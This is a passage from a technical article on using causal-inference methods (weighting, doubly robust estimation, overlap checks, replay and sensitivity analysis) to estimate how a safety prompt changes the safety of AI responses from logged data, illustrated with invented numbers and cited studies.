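| Grounded | Fits the log, then corrects the fit with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Fits the log, then pools both sources to model the remaining error | 4.40 | 24.0% |
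| Representation-EXP | Learns features from the log, then fits the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

The logs helped most when the experiment was very small. Under the simpler reward, with 20,000 logged tasks and 20 randomized ones, regret was 0.0120 for CVCI and 0.0140 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomized tasks, the experiment alone was slightly better, at 0.0118. The pattern was similar in a simulation with known true values. With 20,000 logged tasks and 20 randomized ones, CVCI had the lowest regret at all six strengths of confounding. When the number of randomized tasks rose to 100, the experiment alone had the lowest regret at five of the six.

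These differences are small compared with the noise. EXP-Only doesn't use the log, yet with 20 randomized tasks its regret was 0.0170 in the runs with the smaller log and 0.0140 in those with the larger one. That gap is larger than most gaps between the leading methods. Surprisingly, the confounded log alone came second. The researchers created both the log and the experiment by resampling the same stored summaries, so the benchmark can show how the methods handle confounding the researchers designed, but not how misleading a real log would be.

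They also tried correcting each estimated model value with the average prediction error in the experiment, weighted by the known randomization probabilities. With 800 randomized tasks, this reduced the typical error of the method that used only the log from 0.048 to 0.031. With 100 randomized tasks, it raised the typical error of the method that used only the experiment from 0.109 to 0.250. Those 100 tasks were split among twenty systems, so each correction used about five outcomes.

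A second benchmark used real software bugs and proposed fixes. Representation-EXP's regret was 0.0039 lower than that of the better of OBS-Only and CVCI when the reward depended only on qualities such as the size and focus of a fix. But its regret was 0.0415 higher when the reward gave full weight to whether the fix worked, because its features contained little information about that. Safety estimates could fail in the same way if an operator learns features from user satisfaction, since those features may omit whatever distinguishes a dangerous answer from a helpful one.

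### Why longer conversations fall outside the theorem

The fourth assumption is that users' hidden traits don't affect the output once the context and model are fixed. This is reasonable for a single response from a stateless model but fails for a conversation. After the first response, careless and careful users write different follow-up messages, which affect the model's later outputs. The output of a whole conversation therefore depends on the user's hidden traits, and the first step of the proof no longer works. The simulator can replay the model, but it can't reproduce what the user would have replied.

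Memory between sessions causes the same failure if the log doesn't include what the system remembered about the user. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their theorem to single-round generation for these reasons. An operator can still pick one point in a conversation and regenerate only the next response, with all earlier turns as context. This measures how a different model or prompt affects that response, but not the effect of using it from the start, which would have changed the earlier turns too.

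## Estimating the effect and measuring overlap in the data

Once both assumptions seem plausible, the analyst can estimate the effect from the log. One approach is to predict how safe the response to each task would be under each action. Another is to give some logged tasks more weight than others, and a third combines the two. All three also work for experiments in which the probability of an action differs between tasks.

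### Predicting outcomes or weighting tasks

Let m₁(x) be the safe rate among tasks with covariates x that got the prompt, and m₀(x) the safe rate among those that did not. In outcome regression, the analyst fits a model of each, predicts both rates for every task in the log, and averages the differences:

(1/n) × Σᵢ [ m₁(Xᵢ) − m₀(Xᵢ) ].

In the invented log, the predictions are the four safe rates by risk level and action, so this is the same calculation that gave 90.8% with the prompt and 81.6% without it.

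Inverse-propensity weighting doesn't need a model of safety. Only 10% of low-risk tasks got the prompt, so each one that did has to represent ten low-risk tasks. The estimated safe rates are

with the prompt: (1/n) × Σᵢ AᵢYᵢ / e(Xᵢ),

without it: (1/n) × Σᵢ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ / (1 − e(Xᵢ)).

| Invented data | Tasks | Weight of each | Total weight | Safe responses | Safe responses × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
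| Low-risk, with the prompt | 600 | 10 | 6,000 | 588 | 5,880 |
| High-risk, with the prompt | 3,200 | 1.25 | 4,000 | 2,560 | 3,200 |
| Low-risk, without it | 5,400 | 1.11 | 6,000 | 5,184 | 5,760 |
| High-risk, without it | 800 | 5 | 4,000 | 480 | 2,400 |

The weighted safe responses add up to 9,080 with the prompt and 8,160 without it. Dividing by 10,000 tasks gives safe rates of 90.8% and 81.6% again. For the effect on the treated, each prompted task gets a weight of 1 and each unprompted task gets a weight of e(X)/(1 − e(X)), which is 0.11 for low-risk tasks and 4 for high-risk ones. After weighting, the unprompted tasks have the same mix of risk as the prompted ones and a safe rate of 65.7%, so the effect is again +17.2 points.

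In real logs, chance affects how many tasks get each action. Suppose 630 low-risk tasks happened to get the prompt instead of 600. With the true propensity of 0.1, the formula above would give a safe rate of 93.7%, because the weights now add to 10,300. Dividing by the total weight instead of by n, which is called normalizing, gives 91.0%. Replacing 0.1 with the observed share, 630/6,000, gives exactly 90.8%.

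Zhou and Jia (2021), in *Variance Reduction for Causal Inference*, discuss the surprising result that weighting is more precise with estimated propensities than with the true ones. In the invented log, the standard error of the average effect is 2.8 points with the true propensities and no normalization, 0.9 with the true propensities and normalization, and 0.8 with propensities estimated from the observed shares. Zhou and Jia also warn that estimating propensities well is difficult and requires conditions that often fail. An operator who has logged the true propensities can get the same precision by combining them with a good outcome model.

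### Combining the two models

The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model's predictions and corrects them with the weighted prediction errors. For the safe rate with the prompt, it is

(1/n) × Σᵢ [ m₁(Xᵢ) + Aᵢ(Yᵢ − m₁(Xᵢ)) / e(Xᵢ) ].

The version without the prompt uses m₀, 1 − A and 1 − e in place of m₁, A and e.

Suppose an analyst's outcome model ignores risk and predicts the invented log's raw rate of 82.8% for every prompted task. This prediction is 15.2 points too low for low-risk tasks and 2.8 points too high for high-risk ones. With the right propensities, the correction adds 0.6 × 15.2 − 0.4 × 2.8 = 8.0 points, which brings the estimate to 90.8%. If instead the outcome model is right but the analyst gives every task the same propensity of 0.38, the prediction errors average zero within each risk level, so the wrong propensities do not bias the estimate. If both models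 ignore risk, the estimator returns the raw difference of −8.5 points.

In practice both models are usually somewhat wrong. With hats for the fitted models, the bias in the safe rate with the prompt is

E[ (ê(X) − e(X)) × (m̂₁(X) − m₁(X)) / ê(X) ].

The bias of the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of the outcome and propensity models' errors, so it is small if both errors are small, but dividing by a small estimated probability can make it large. Suppose the outcome model predicts that 70% of high-risk responses are safe without the prompt, when the truth is 60%. Outcome regression then estimates the overall rate without the prompt as 85.6% instead of 81.6%. If the propensity model estimates the high-risk propensity as 0.75 instead of 0.80, the doubly robust estimate is 82.4%, only 0.8 points too high. If the estimated propensity is 0.90, the doubly robust estimate is 77.6%,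 as far from the truth as outcome regression. The estimated probability of going without the prompt is then 0.10 instead of 0.20, and dividing by it makes the correction twice as large as it should be.

Flexible models need one more precaution, cross-fitting. A model that has memorized the labels makes no errors on its own training data, so the correction disappears. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a standard procedure, which for a log of tasks looks like this:

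1. Split the tasks at random into K parts, often five or ten. Tasks from the same user or template should stay together.
2. For each part, fit the outcome and propensity models on all the other parts.
3. Use those models to compute the terms in the formula for the tasks in the part left out.
4. Average the terms over all tasks. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the terms divided by √n is the standard error.

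With cross-fitting, simple confidence intervals are usually valid if each model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 tasks. Outcome regression alone needs an error well below n^(−1/2), or 0.01. These rates are for large samples, so the numbers are only a rough guide, but the gap is large. When Gui and Veitch used a language model for outcome regression on text, the simple intervals almost never contained the true effect.

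Choosing between candidate models by how well they predict the labels can also go wrong, as it did with the random forest that Doutreligne and Varoquaux tested. They recommend comparing models on held-out data by a different error, the R-risk:

E[ ( (Y − m(X)) − (A − e(X)) × τ̂(X) )² ],

where m(X) is the safe rate for tasks with covariates X regardless of action and τ̂(X) is the candidate's estimate of the effect. The R-risk rewards a model for explaining how safety changes with the action, not for knowing which tasks are dangerous. It gives little weight to tasks whose action was nearly certain, though, so it can't show which model extrapolates best to them.

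### What double robustness doesn't protect against

The method is less robust than its name suggests. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that the guarantees for all three estimators hold only under the standard causal assumptions. In the version of the invented data with hidden adversarial framing, all three give +2.5 points instead of +9.2, even if both models fit the log perfectly.

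Missing overlap can be just as hard to notice. Suppose again that every high-risk task gets the prompt. The data then contain no unprompted high-risk tasks, so the software never divides by zero and gives no warning. It reports an effect of +33.2 points without normalization and −5.2 with it. The doubly robust estimator uses the outcome model's extrapolations for unprompted high-risk tasks without correcting them, because there are no observed outcomes from which to calculate prediction errors.

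### Checking overlap before looking at the effect

Analysts should check overlap before they see any estimated effects, so they aren't tempted to choose the adjustment that gives the result they want. The simplest check is to count the tasks with each action in every group that matters for safety. A log with thousands of unprompted tasks may have none that involve self-harm or weapons, and an overall summary may not show this.

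The next check is to plot the estimated propensities separately for tasks with and without the prompt. In the original invented log, 84% of prompted tasks have a propensity of 0.8 and the rest have 0.1. For unprompted tasks, 13% have a propensity of 0.8 and the rest have 0.1. The two groups differ a lot, but each contains tasks with both propensities. If the propensities were near 1 for prompted tasks and near 0 for unprompted ones, the log would contain almost no comparable tasks.

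A common summary of a propensity model is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompted task has a higher estimated propensity than a randomly chosen unprompted one (with ties counting half). It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. A high AUC is a problem here, though not for most classifiers, because it means that the covariates nearly determine the action, leaving few similar tasks to compare. The AUC in the original log is 0.86. If 99% of high-risk tasks got the prompt, it would be 0.93. An analyst who tunes the propensity model for a higher AUC may add variables that should be left out because they predict only the action.

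A low AUC doesn't show that the analysis is sound either. Leaving out the risk column lowers the AUC to 0.5 and gives an estimated effect of −8.5 points.

The AUC depends only on how the propensities rank the tasks, but the weights depend on their values, so the analyst also has to check calibration. If the propensities are well calibrated, about 70% of the tasks with an estimated propensity of 0.7 should have received the prompt. Analysts often average the gaps between estimated and observed shares to get the expected calibration error. Small gaps matter most near 0 and 1. If the estimated propensity is 0.98 and the true one is 0.99, an unprompted task gets a weight of 50 instead of 100.

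The next check is covariate balance. After weighting, the tasks with and without the prompt should have the same average for every covariate. In the original log, 84% of prompted tasks and 13% of unprompted ones are high-risk before weighting, and 40% of both are afterwards. Features left out of the propensity model, such as the length of the request, are worth checking too. But good balance on the recorded features does not show that unrecorded ones are balanced. In the data with hidden framing, risk is perfectly balanced after weighting, yet 59% of the prompted high-risk tasks have an adversarial framing, compared with 12.5% of the unprompted ones.

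Finally, the analyst should look at the largest weights, read the tasks they belong to, and compute the effective sample size for each action:

(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

If all weights are equal, this equals the number of tasks. In the original invented log, it is 1,538 for the 3,800 prompted tasks and 3,750 for the 6,200 unprompted ones.

Much smaller effective sample sizes are common when the actions being compared differ a lot. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, had records for 44,894 patients but an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21% of the sample. It cites 10% as a common minimum. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) used stored responses to estimate how well a model would do if it drew N responses and kept the one with the best score. The effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about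 25 at N = 256.

### When 99% of high-risk tasks get the prompt

Suppose the invented operator gives the prompt to 3,960 of the 4,000 high-risk tasks and, as before, to 600 low-risk tasks. Of the 40 high-risk tasks without the prompt, 24 have safe responses.

| Invented data | 80% of high-risk tasks prompted | 99% prompted |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk tasks without the prompt | 800 | 40 |
| Largest weight among tasks without it | 5 | 100 |
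| Tasks without it | 6,200 | 5,440 |
| Their effective sample size | 3,750 | 246 |
| Standard error of the safe rate without it | 0.7 points | 3.1 points |

The 40 high-risk tasks make up less than 1% of the tasks without the prompt but carry 40% of the weight. The effective sample size of 246 slightly overstates the estimate's precision. A simple random sample of 246 tasks would give a standard error of 2.5 points, while the estimate's standard error is 3.1. The formula for effective sample size uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for the labels varying most among the high-risk tasks, which have the largest weights.

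The estimated average effect is still +9.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about +3 to +15. This estimate now depends heavily on the propensity model. Estimating the propensity for high-risk tasks as 0.98 instead of 0.99 would add only 0.004 to the average calibration error, but would raise the estimated safe rate without the prompt from 81.6% to 87.0%.

Many analysts respond to large weights by clipping the propensities (also called truncation), which means replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. With limits of 0.05 and 0.95, the 40 tasks get a weight of 20 instead of 100. This brings back part of the original confounding, because high-risk tasks now make up 12% of the total weight without the prompt but 41% with it. With normalized weights, the estimated safe rates are 91.8% without the prompt and 90.6% with it, so the estimated effect changes from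 +9.2 points to −1.1.

By the usual measures, though, the clipped estimate looks better than the correct one. Its effective sample size without the prompt is 2,040, and its confidence interval runs from about −3 to +1. Another check, used in the stroke study, would have caught the problem. It compares a doubly robust estimate with one from outcome models alone. In that study, the gap between the two was 0.055, above the limit of 0.02. In the invented data, outcome regression gives +9.2 points, over ten points more than clipped weighting. Clipping does less harm in a doubly robust estimator if the outcome model is good, but that model has only 40 tasks from which to learn about unprompted high-risk responses.

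Trimming drops the tasks with extreme propensities. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that this changes the question, whereas clipping is meant to answer the original question but may introduce bias. Here, trimming removes all 4,000 high-risk tasks and leaves an effect of +2.0 points, which is correct for low-risk tasks.

Overlap weights change the question more gradually. Each prompted task gets a weight of 1 − e(X), and each unprompted task gets e(X). No weight can exceed 1, and each kind of task counts in proportion to e(X) × (1 − e(X)), which is largest when both actions were equally likely. In the original data, this product is 0.09 for low-risk tasks and 0.16 for high-risk ones, and the estimated effect is

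(0.6 × 0.09 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.16 × 20) / (0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.16) = 11.8 points.

| Method, in the invented data | Effect with 80% of high-risk tasks prompted | Effect with 99% prompted (standard error) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | +9.2 | +9.2 (3.1) | Average effect over all tasks |
| Clipping to 0.05–0.95 | +9.2 | −1.1 (1.0) | The same question, but with a large bias |
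| Trimming outside 0.05–0.95 | +9.2 | +2.0 (0.6) | Average effect over tasks whose action was not nearly certain |
| Overlap weights | +11.8 | +3.2 (0.8) | Average effect that counts tasks most where both actions were common |

The cut-off for trimming is partly arbitrary. Liu and colleagues generally consider values from 0.05 to 0.2 and acknowledge there is no clear rule for choosing among them. In the original invented data, trimming at 0.05 keeps every task. Trimming at 0.15 removes the low-risk tasks, whose propensity is 0.1, and the estimate rises from +9.2 to +20 points. Overlap weights avoid the cut-off, but how much each task counts depends on how often the operator used the prompt on similar tasks in the past. If the operator had used the prompt on 99% of high-risk tasks instead of 80%, high-risk tasks would make up 7% of the total overlap weight instead of 54%, and the estimate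 would fall from +11.8 to +3.2, even though the prompt's effect on each type of task would be the same.

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 simulated data sets with poor overlap. When the propensity model was right, the intervals for trimmed and overlap-weighted effects contained the true value about 95% of the time, while those for the ordinary average effects did not. When the model left out important terms, most of the intervals failed. Liu and colleagues advise choosing the type of effect in advance, based on the scientific question, and treating the alternatives as supplementary.

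Analyses of a safety prompt usually aim to measure its effect on high-risk tasks, so estimates from trimming or overlap weights are poor substitutes for the average effect here. It seems better to report the effects by risk level, as +2 points for low-risk tasks and +20 points for high-risk tasks, with an interval from about +5 to +35 for the latter. The operator can also use the wide interval to decide which tasks to replay.

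### Why even weights can mislead

Sometimes the action is the whole text of a response, as when an analyst uses one model's logged responses to estimate how another model would perform. Each response's weight is then the probability that the new model would write it, divided by the probability that the logged model would. *OTROPE* (2026) explains that small differences in the probability of each token (a word or part of one) multiply over a response. If the new model is 5% more likely than the logged model to choose each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 17,000.

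Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried this with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. They logged responses from Llama 3.3 70B and estimated the quality of four other configurations, using grades from GPT-5 as the reference. One configuration used the same model and prompt with a different random seed, so all its weights should have been 1, but its effective sample size was only 26% of the sample. This suggests the recorded probabilities were unreliable. The effective sample size was below 1% for each of the other three configurations.

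A procedure for evening out the weights raised those three to between 82% and 95%. The resulting estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs of configurations correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to gaps in the log. For the three genuinely different configurations, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses were of a kind that the new configuration would typically write. Evening out the weights doesn't add the missing responses to the log, just as clipping doesn't add more unprompted high-risk tasks.

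Generating new responses and scoring them with a corrected judge ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly. A doubly robust estimator that also used the logged responses ranked 94.1% correctly, so the logged responses didn't help. The outcome was general quality, and the reference grades came from a model, but safety labels would have the same problem with the weights. An operator who only wants the effect of adding a safety prompt can avoid that problem by treating the prompt as the action, because the weight then depends on a single probability per task.

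### Reconstructed propensities in a health-coaching log

When nobody logged the propensities, the analyst has to reconstruct them. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this for a chatbot that discussed people's health data with them. Seven students had 350 exchanges with it and rated 280 of them. At each turn, the system chose a tool (web search, running code, email or none) and a concise or detailed style. The outcomes were whether the tool worked and how satisfied the user was, so the study illustrates the method but doesn't provide evidence about safety.

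Ozolcer and Bae trained one classifier to predict the choice of tool and another to predict the style, using features of the conversation and the user. They multiplied the two probabilities, which assumes that the choices are independent given those features. The expected calibration error was 0.050 for style but 0.157 for tools. If an estimated propensity of 0.25 is off by 0.157, the true value could be 0.09 or 0.41, and the correct weight could be 11 or 2.5 instead of 4.

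They capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them, or about one exchange. This is only limited reassurance, because a few weights of 40 could dominate an estimate from such a small log without reaching the cap. They also kept their "always use a tool" rule close to the logged behavior by drawing the type of tool in the proportions the system had used in similar situations.

Always using a tool had the highest combined score, at 0.304, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.524, while never using one scored 0.044. The combined score weighted two component scores by the user's health literacy, but always using a tool scored lower than never using one on both components. Always using a tool also seemed to harm users with low health literacy and high self-confidence, whose estimated satisfaction was 1.4 standard deviations lower. With seven users divided into four types, that difference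 could easily reflect one person's taste. The study shows that an analyst can carry out every step with reconstructed propensities, but this log was too small and its tool propensities too uncertain to support a choice between the rules.

### When only some responses have human labels

Ozolcer and Bae also had to account for the 20% of exchanges that users had not rated. Safety evaluations often have the same problem on a larger scale. Guerdan and colleagues point out that raters may opt out of rating highly sensitive content, which would make the labeled responses unrepresentative of the unlabeled ones.

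Labelling a response is like taking an action that reveals the response's outcome, and the analyst needs the same two assumptions. Let Z be everything recorded about the task, the action and the response, and let L = 1 if the response has a human label. Unconfoundedness means that, given Z, whether a response gets a label is independent of what that label would be. Overlap means that every kind of response had some chance of being labelled. Unlike an analysis of the safety prompt, this analysis can adjust for the response, because raters read it before deciding whether to label it.

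Suppose the operator draws 1,000 tasks, runs them with and without the prompt, and asks raters to label the responses. Some responses are disturbing to read. With or without the prompt, 95% of the ordinary responses and 40% of the disturbing ones are safe, and raters provide labels for 90% of the ordinary ones and 20% of the disturbing ones.

| Invented data | With the prompt | Without it | Difference |
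|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbing responses | 200 | 400 | |
| True safe rate | 84.0% | 73.0% | +11.0 points |
| Labelled responses | 760 | 620 | |
| Safe rate among them | 92.1% | 87.9% | +4.2 points |

The labelled responses show less than half of the true effect because the prompt works by preventing the kind of response that raters skip. Weighting each labelled response by one over its probability of being labelled recovers the true rates. For the prompted tasks, this gives 684/0.9 + 16/0.2 = 840 safe responses out of 1,000.

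The doubly robust formula carries over as well. Let h(Z) be a prediction of the human label, for instance from a judge's score, and ℓ(Z) the probability of getting a label. The estimated safe rate is

(1/n) × Σᵢ [ h(Zᵢ) + Lᵢ(Yᵢ − h(Zᵢ)) / ℓ(Zᵢ) ].

Guerdan and colleagues use a more general version that also corrects for differences between the people who rate the responses and the people whose opinion matters. They add ratings from a language model that plays a person with given characteristics. The estimate is valid if either the prediction model or the weighting model is good enough. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, their intervals stayed valid under stronger selection than the intervals from existing methods did.

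Neither model helps if raters skip a response because of something that Z doesn't capture. Suppose that, among the 200 disturbing responses with the prompt, raters label 32 of the 80 safe ones but only 8 of the 120 unsafe ones. They still label 20% of the group, but the weighted estimate of the safe rate is 92% instead of 84%. If they label none of the disturbing responses, overlap fails, and from the labels alone we can tell only that the safe rate is between 76% and 96%.

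An operator can choose at random which responses to send for labelling, with known probabilities that are higher for the most uncertain cases. This accounts for the operator's own selection but not for opt-outs, so the log should record each opt-out, ideally with a reason. Each action needs some labels, as when correcting a judge's errors. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per configuration to check that the predictions are right on average. In their tests, three configurations passed this check and the one told to be unhelpful failed. The predictions overstated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

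In a log where each task gets only one action, an analyst who relies on weighting has to multiply each task's action weight by its label weight. If a high-risk task had a 20% chance of going without the prompt and its response had a 20% chance of getting a label, its combined weight is 5 × 5 = 25. The analyst should compute the effective sample size from the combined weights, because the action weights and the label weights can each look acceptable when checked alone.

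## Checking whether hidden confounding could change the answer

In the invented data with hidden adversarial framing, the estimated average effect is +2.5 points instead of +9.2, even though every diagnostic looks good. No weight exceeds 10, the effective sample sizes are large, and the share of high-risk tasks is the same in both groups after weighting. These diagnostics show only how well the analyst has adjusted for the recorded covariates, which don't include framing.

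### Why the log alone can't confirm unconfoundedness

Among tasks with the same covariates, the safe rate without the prompt is an average over the tasks that went without it and the tasks that got it:

P(Y(0) = 1) = P(A = 0) × P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 0) + P(A = 1) × P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1).

We can compute the first three quantities on the right from the log, but not the last, which is how safe the prompted tasks would have been without the prompt. For the high-risk tasks, the sum is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × an unknown number. If we assume unconfoundedness, the unknown number is also 0.75 and the overall rate is 75%. The true number is 0.5625, which makes the overall rate 60%. The log is consistent with any value between 0 and 1, so without further assumptions, the prompt's effect on the prompted high-risk tasks could be anywhere from −21.9 to +78.1 percentage points, and a longer log wouldn't narrow that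 range.

Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, call assumptions of this kind untestable by nature. They say one common failure of causal studies is that researchers assume, without good reason, that they have measured all the relevant confounders.

Covariate balance after propensity weighting can't rule out hidden confounding. The weighting is designed to balance the covariates in the propensity model, so balance on them mainly shows that the weighting worked. Balance on a recorded feature left out of the model is somewhat more informative, but only about hidden features correlated with it. The checks below use other kinds of evidence.

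### Outcomes and actions that should show no effect

A negative-control outcome is one that the action can't have changed but that the suspected confounder would be related to. The analyst repeats the safety analysis with the same covariates and method, but replaces the safety label with this outcome. The estimated effect should be zero.

Events from before the action can help reveal hidden confounding. Suppose the operator can look up whether each account had a request blocked in the previous month. In the invented data, 30% of high-risk tasks with an adversarial framing come from accounts with such a block, compared with 10% of other high-risk tasks. Adversarial framings are more common among the prompted tasks, so the share is 21.9% for prompted high-risk tasks and 12.5% for unprompted ones. The prompt can't have caused the earlier blocks, so this gap of 9.4 points (standard error 1.4)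 shows that the two groups differ in some way that risk level doesn't capture.

A failure like this doesn't show how large the bias in the safety estimate is, and there may be no bias if the difference between the groups doesn't affect how the model responds. A pass is reassuring only about confounders that would also have affected the control outcome. For instance, blocked requests could reveal a difference in users' intentions, but probably not in language or document length. The control outcome also has to be common enough for a difference to be detectable. If blocks were a hundred times rarer, the difference would be hard to distinguish from chance.

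A negative-control action can't affect the response, but people choose it for much the same reasons as the real action. Suppose the operator's staff also mark some tasks for later human review, and the model never sees the mark. They mark half of the high-risk tasks that have an adversarial framing and a tenth of those that don't. Among the 800 high-risk tasks that got no safety prompt, 63.3% of the marked tasks and 77.1% of the unmarked ones have safe responses, a difference of almost 14 points (with a standard error just under 5). Since the mark can't cause this difference, the staff must be noticing a danger that the covariates miss, and they probably use the same information when they add the prompt. If marked and unmarked tasks were equally safe, that would be reassuring only if the same people made both decisions with the same information.

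Tasks where the prompt was switched on but a software fault kept it from being delivered can be an even better control. They went through exactly the same selection as the tasks that received the prompt.

### Comparing the log with a randomized subset

The operator can also randomize the prompt for a small sample of tasks and compare the result with the estimate from the log. Suppose the operator randomizes 400 of the invented high-risk tasks, half to each action. The expected safe rates are 80% and 60%, a difference of 20 points, while the log gives an estimate of +3.1 points. The gap is 16.9 points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 26, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With only 100 randomized tasks, the same gap would have an interval from about −1 to 35, which includes zero. An analyst who looked only for a significant difference would accept the log's estimate even though it was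 badly wrong. It's better to report the interval for the gap and ask whether the largest bias inside it would change the decision.

The randomized tasks have to be a random sample of the tasks the log estimate covers. If the operator excluded requests about weapons from the experiment, the analyst has to drop them from the log too, since the effect may differ for those requests. The prompt, model version and judge also have to be the same in the experiment and the log. If the check still fails, the analyst should use the randomized estimate.

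### Watching the estimate as covariates are added

An operator with no experiment can add covariates in a planned order and see how much the estimate changes. The reasoning is that if good measures of the suspected confounders hardly change it, the confounding that remains unmeasured probably wouldn't change it much either.

Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, show a case where this worked well. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to estimate how the use of certain painkillers was related to later psychiatric diagnoses. They added 14 characteristics one at a time, each time choosing the one that changed the estimate most. The ratio of risks fell from 1.24 with no adjustment to 1.15 with all 14, and was within 1% of the final value after five. But they assumed for the exercise that the 14 included every confounder. In a real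 study, the estimate may stop changing only because the researchers have no more useful covariates to add.

The invented high-risk tasks show how this can go wrong.

| Invented data: covariates within high-risk tasks | Estimated effect of the prompt |
|---|---|
| None | +3.1 points |
| Whether the account had an earlier block | +3.8 points |
| An imperfect flag for adversarial framing | +9.3 points |
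| The framing itself | +20.0 points |

An analyst who stopped after the second row would see a change of less than one point and might call the estimate robust. But the earlier blocks are too weakly related to the framing to stand in for it. A large change is a clearer warning, because it shows that the first estimate depended on which variables the analyst recorded. However, the direction of the change doesn't reliably show whether the true effect is higher or lower. For example, adjusting for which server handled each task, which affected only the choice of action, moved the estimate from +3.1 to +0.3.

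### Replaying the log under the default action

Replay allows a much more direct check, because it can supply the potential outcome missing from the log. The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove from each stored task whatever the logged action added, and run it under the default action, in this case without the safety prompt.
2. Have the same judge label all the new responses without knowing which action each task originally received.
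3. Within each covariate group, compare the safe rate of the tasks that had received the prompt with that of the tasks that had not.
4. For the tasks that originally ran without the prompt, compare the new labels with the logged ones.

If unconfoundedness holds, the two rates in step 3 differ only by chance. The table shows what the operator would find in the data with hidden framing, including a second round with the prompt on every task.

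| Invented data with hidden framing | Tasks that had received the prompt | Tasks that had not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, replayed without the prompt | 96.0% | 96.0% | 0.0 |
| High-risk, replayed without the prompt | 56.3% | 75.0% | −18.8 points |
| High-risk, replayed with the prompt | 78.1% | 87.5% | −9.4 points |

The low-risk tasks pass and the high-risk ones fail badly, with a difference of −18.8 points. That difference is also the bias in the log's estimate. The prompt's effect on the treated high-risk tasks is +21.9 points, and adding the bias gives the +3.1 in the log. The operator can learn this without replaying every task, because 400 high-risk tasks from each group give a standard error of 3.3 points for the difference.

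If the check fails, the analyst can read some of the tasks, guess what separates the groups, record that feature as a covariate and compare again. Once adversarial framing is recorded, the replayed safe rates without the prompt are 80% in both groups for unframed tasks and 40% in both for framed ones. Few other fields have a way to confirm that a newly added covariate was the missing one.

Passing the check without the prompt supports unconfoundedness only for Y(0). That is enough to estimate the effect on the treated, but estimating the average effect also requires the comparison with the prompt on. Even if both checks pass, they only compare averages within groups, so they would miss two confounders whose biases happened to cancel.

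The check also depends on a faithful replay. Jin and Syrgkanis note that operators can often store prompts, retrieved documents and records of tool use and supply them again. If anything is missing, the check can give a false pass. For example, if the adversarial framing was in an earlier turn that the operator didn't keep, every high-risk task would be replayed without it. Both groups would then be 80% safe, and the log would pass. The comparison in step 4 can help reveal this, because the tasks without the prompt were 75% safe in the log, so a replayed rate of 80% is a sign that something is missing. A newer version of the model could also cause a false pass if it handled adversarial framings as well as ordinary requests.

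An operator who can faithfully replay tasks under both actions can use a crossed design instead, and doesn't need the logged choices to learn how the prompt changes the response. The check is more useful when the operator can replay only the default, for instance because the other action used a model that the provider has since retired or referred the task to a human. Comparing the logged responses under that other action with replays of the same tasks under the default then gives the effect on the treated.

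The check is less useful when the outcome is what the user does next. It can still show whether one action was applied to more dangerous texts, but the replays would not distinguish a careful user from a careless one who sent the same text.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

When replay and randomization are both impossible, the analyst can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how much confounding it would take to change the conclusion. According to Cinelli and colleagues, its best-known success came in the 1950s dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued that a gene might cause people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues showed that such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the data, which most experts found implausible.

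Ding and VanderWeele (2015) generalized this argument in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*. Their method applies to ratios of risks, so the outcome here is an unsafe response. Among the high-risk tasks in the hidden-framing data, 21.9% of responses are unsafe with the prompt and 25.0% without it, a ratio of 0.875. The true risks are 20% with the prompt and 40% without it, a ratio of 0.50.

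Two numbers describe the hidden confounder. R_A is its link with the action. It is the frequency of a feature among prompted tasks divided by its frequency among unprompted ones, taking the feature's value (present or absent, for example) that makes this ratio largest. R_Y is its link with the outcome, the largest ratio between the unsafe rates of tasks that got the same action but differ in the hidden feature. Ding and VanderWeele prove that

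true ratio ≥ observed ratio / B, where B = R_A × R_Y / (R_A + R_Y − 1).

B is called the bounding factor, and it comes from the worst case. In that case, the feature multiplies the unsafe rate by R_Y, every prompted task has the feature, and a share 1/R_A of the unprompted tasks has it, which is the smallest share that R_A allows. If the prompt has no effect, the unsafe rate among prompted tasks is R_Y times the rate for tasks without the feature, and the unsafe rate among unprompted tasks is 1 + (R_Y − 1)/R_A times that rate. Dividing the first by the second gives B.

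In the invented data, 59.4% of prompted high-risk tasks have an adversarial framing, compared with 12.5% of unprompted ones, so R_A = 4.75. The framing triples the unsafe rate with or without the prompt, so R_Y = 3. The bounding factor is 4.75 × 3 / 6.75 = 2.11, so the true ratio must be at least 0.875/2.11 = 0.41. The actual distortion, 0.875/0.50 = 1.75, is smaller than the bounding factor because not every prompted task has the framing.

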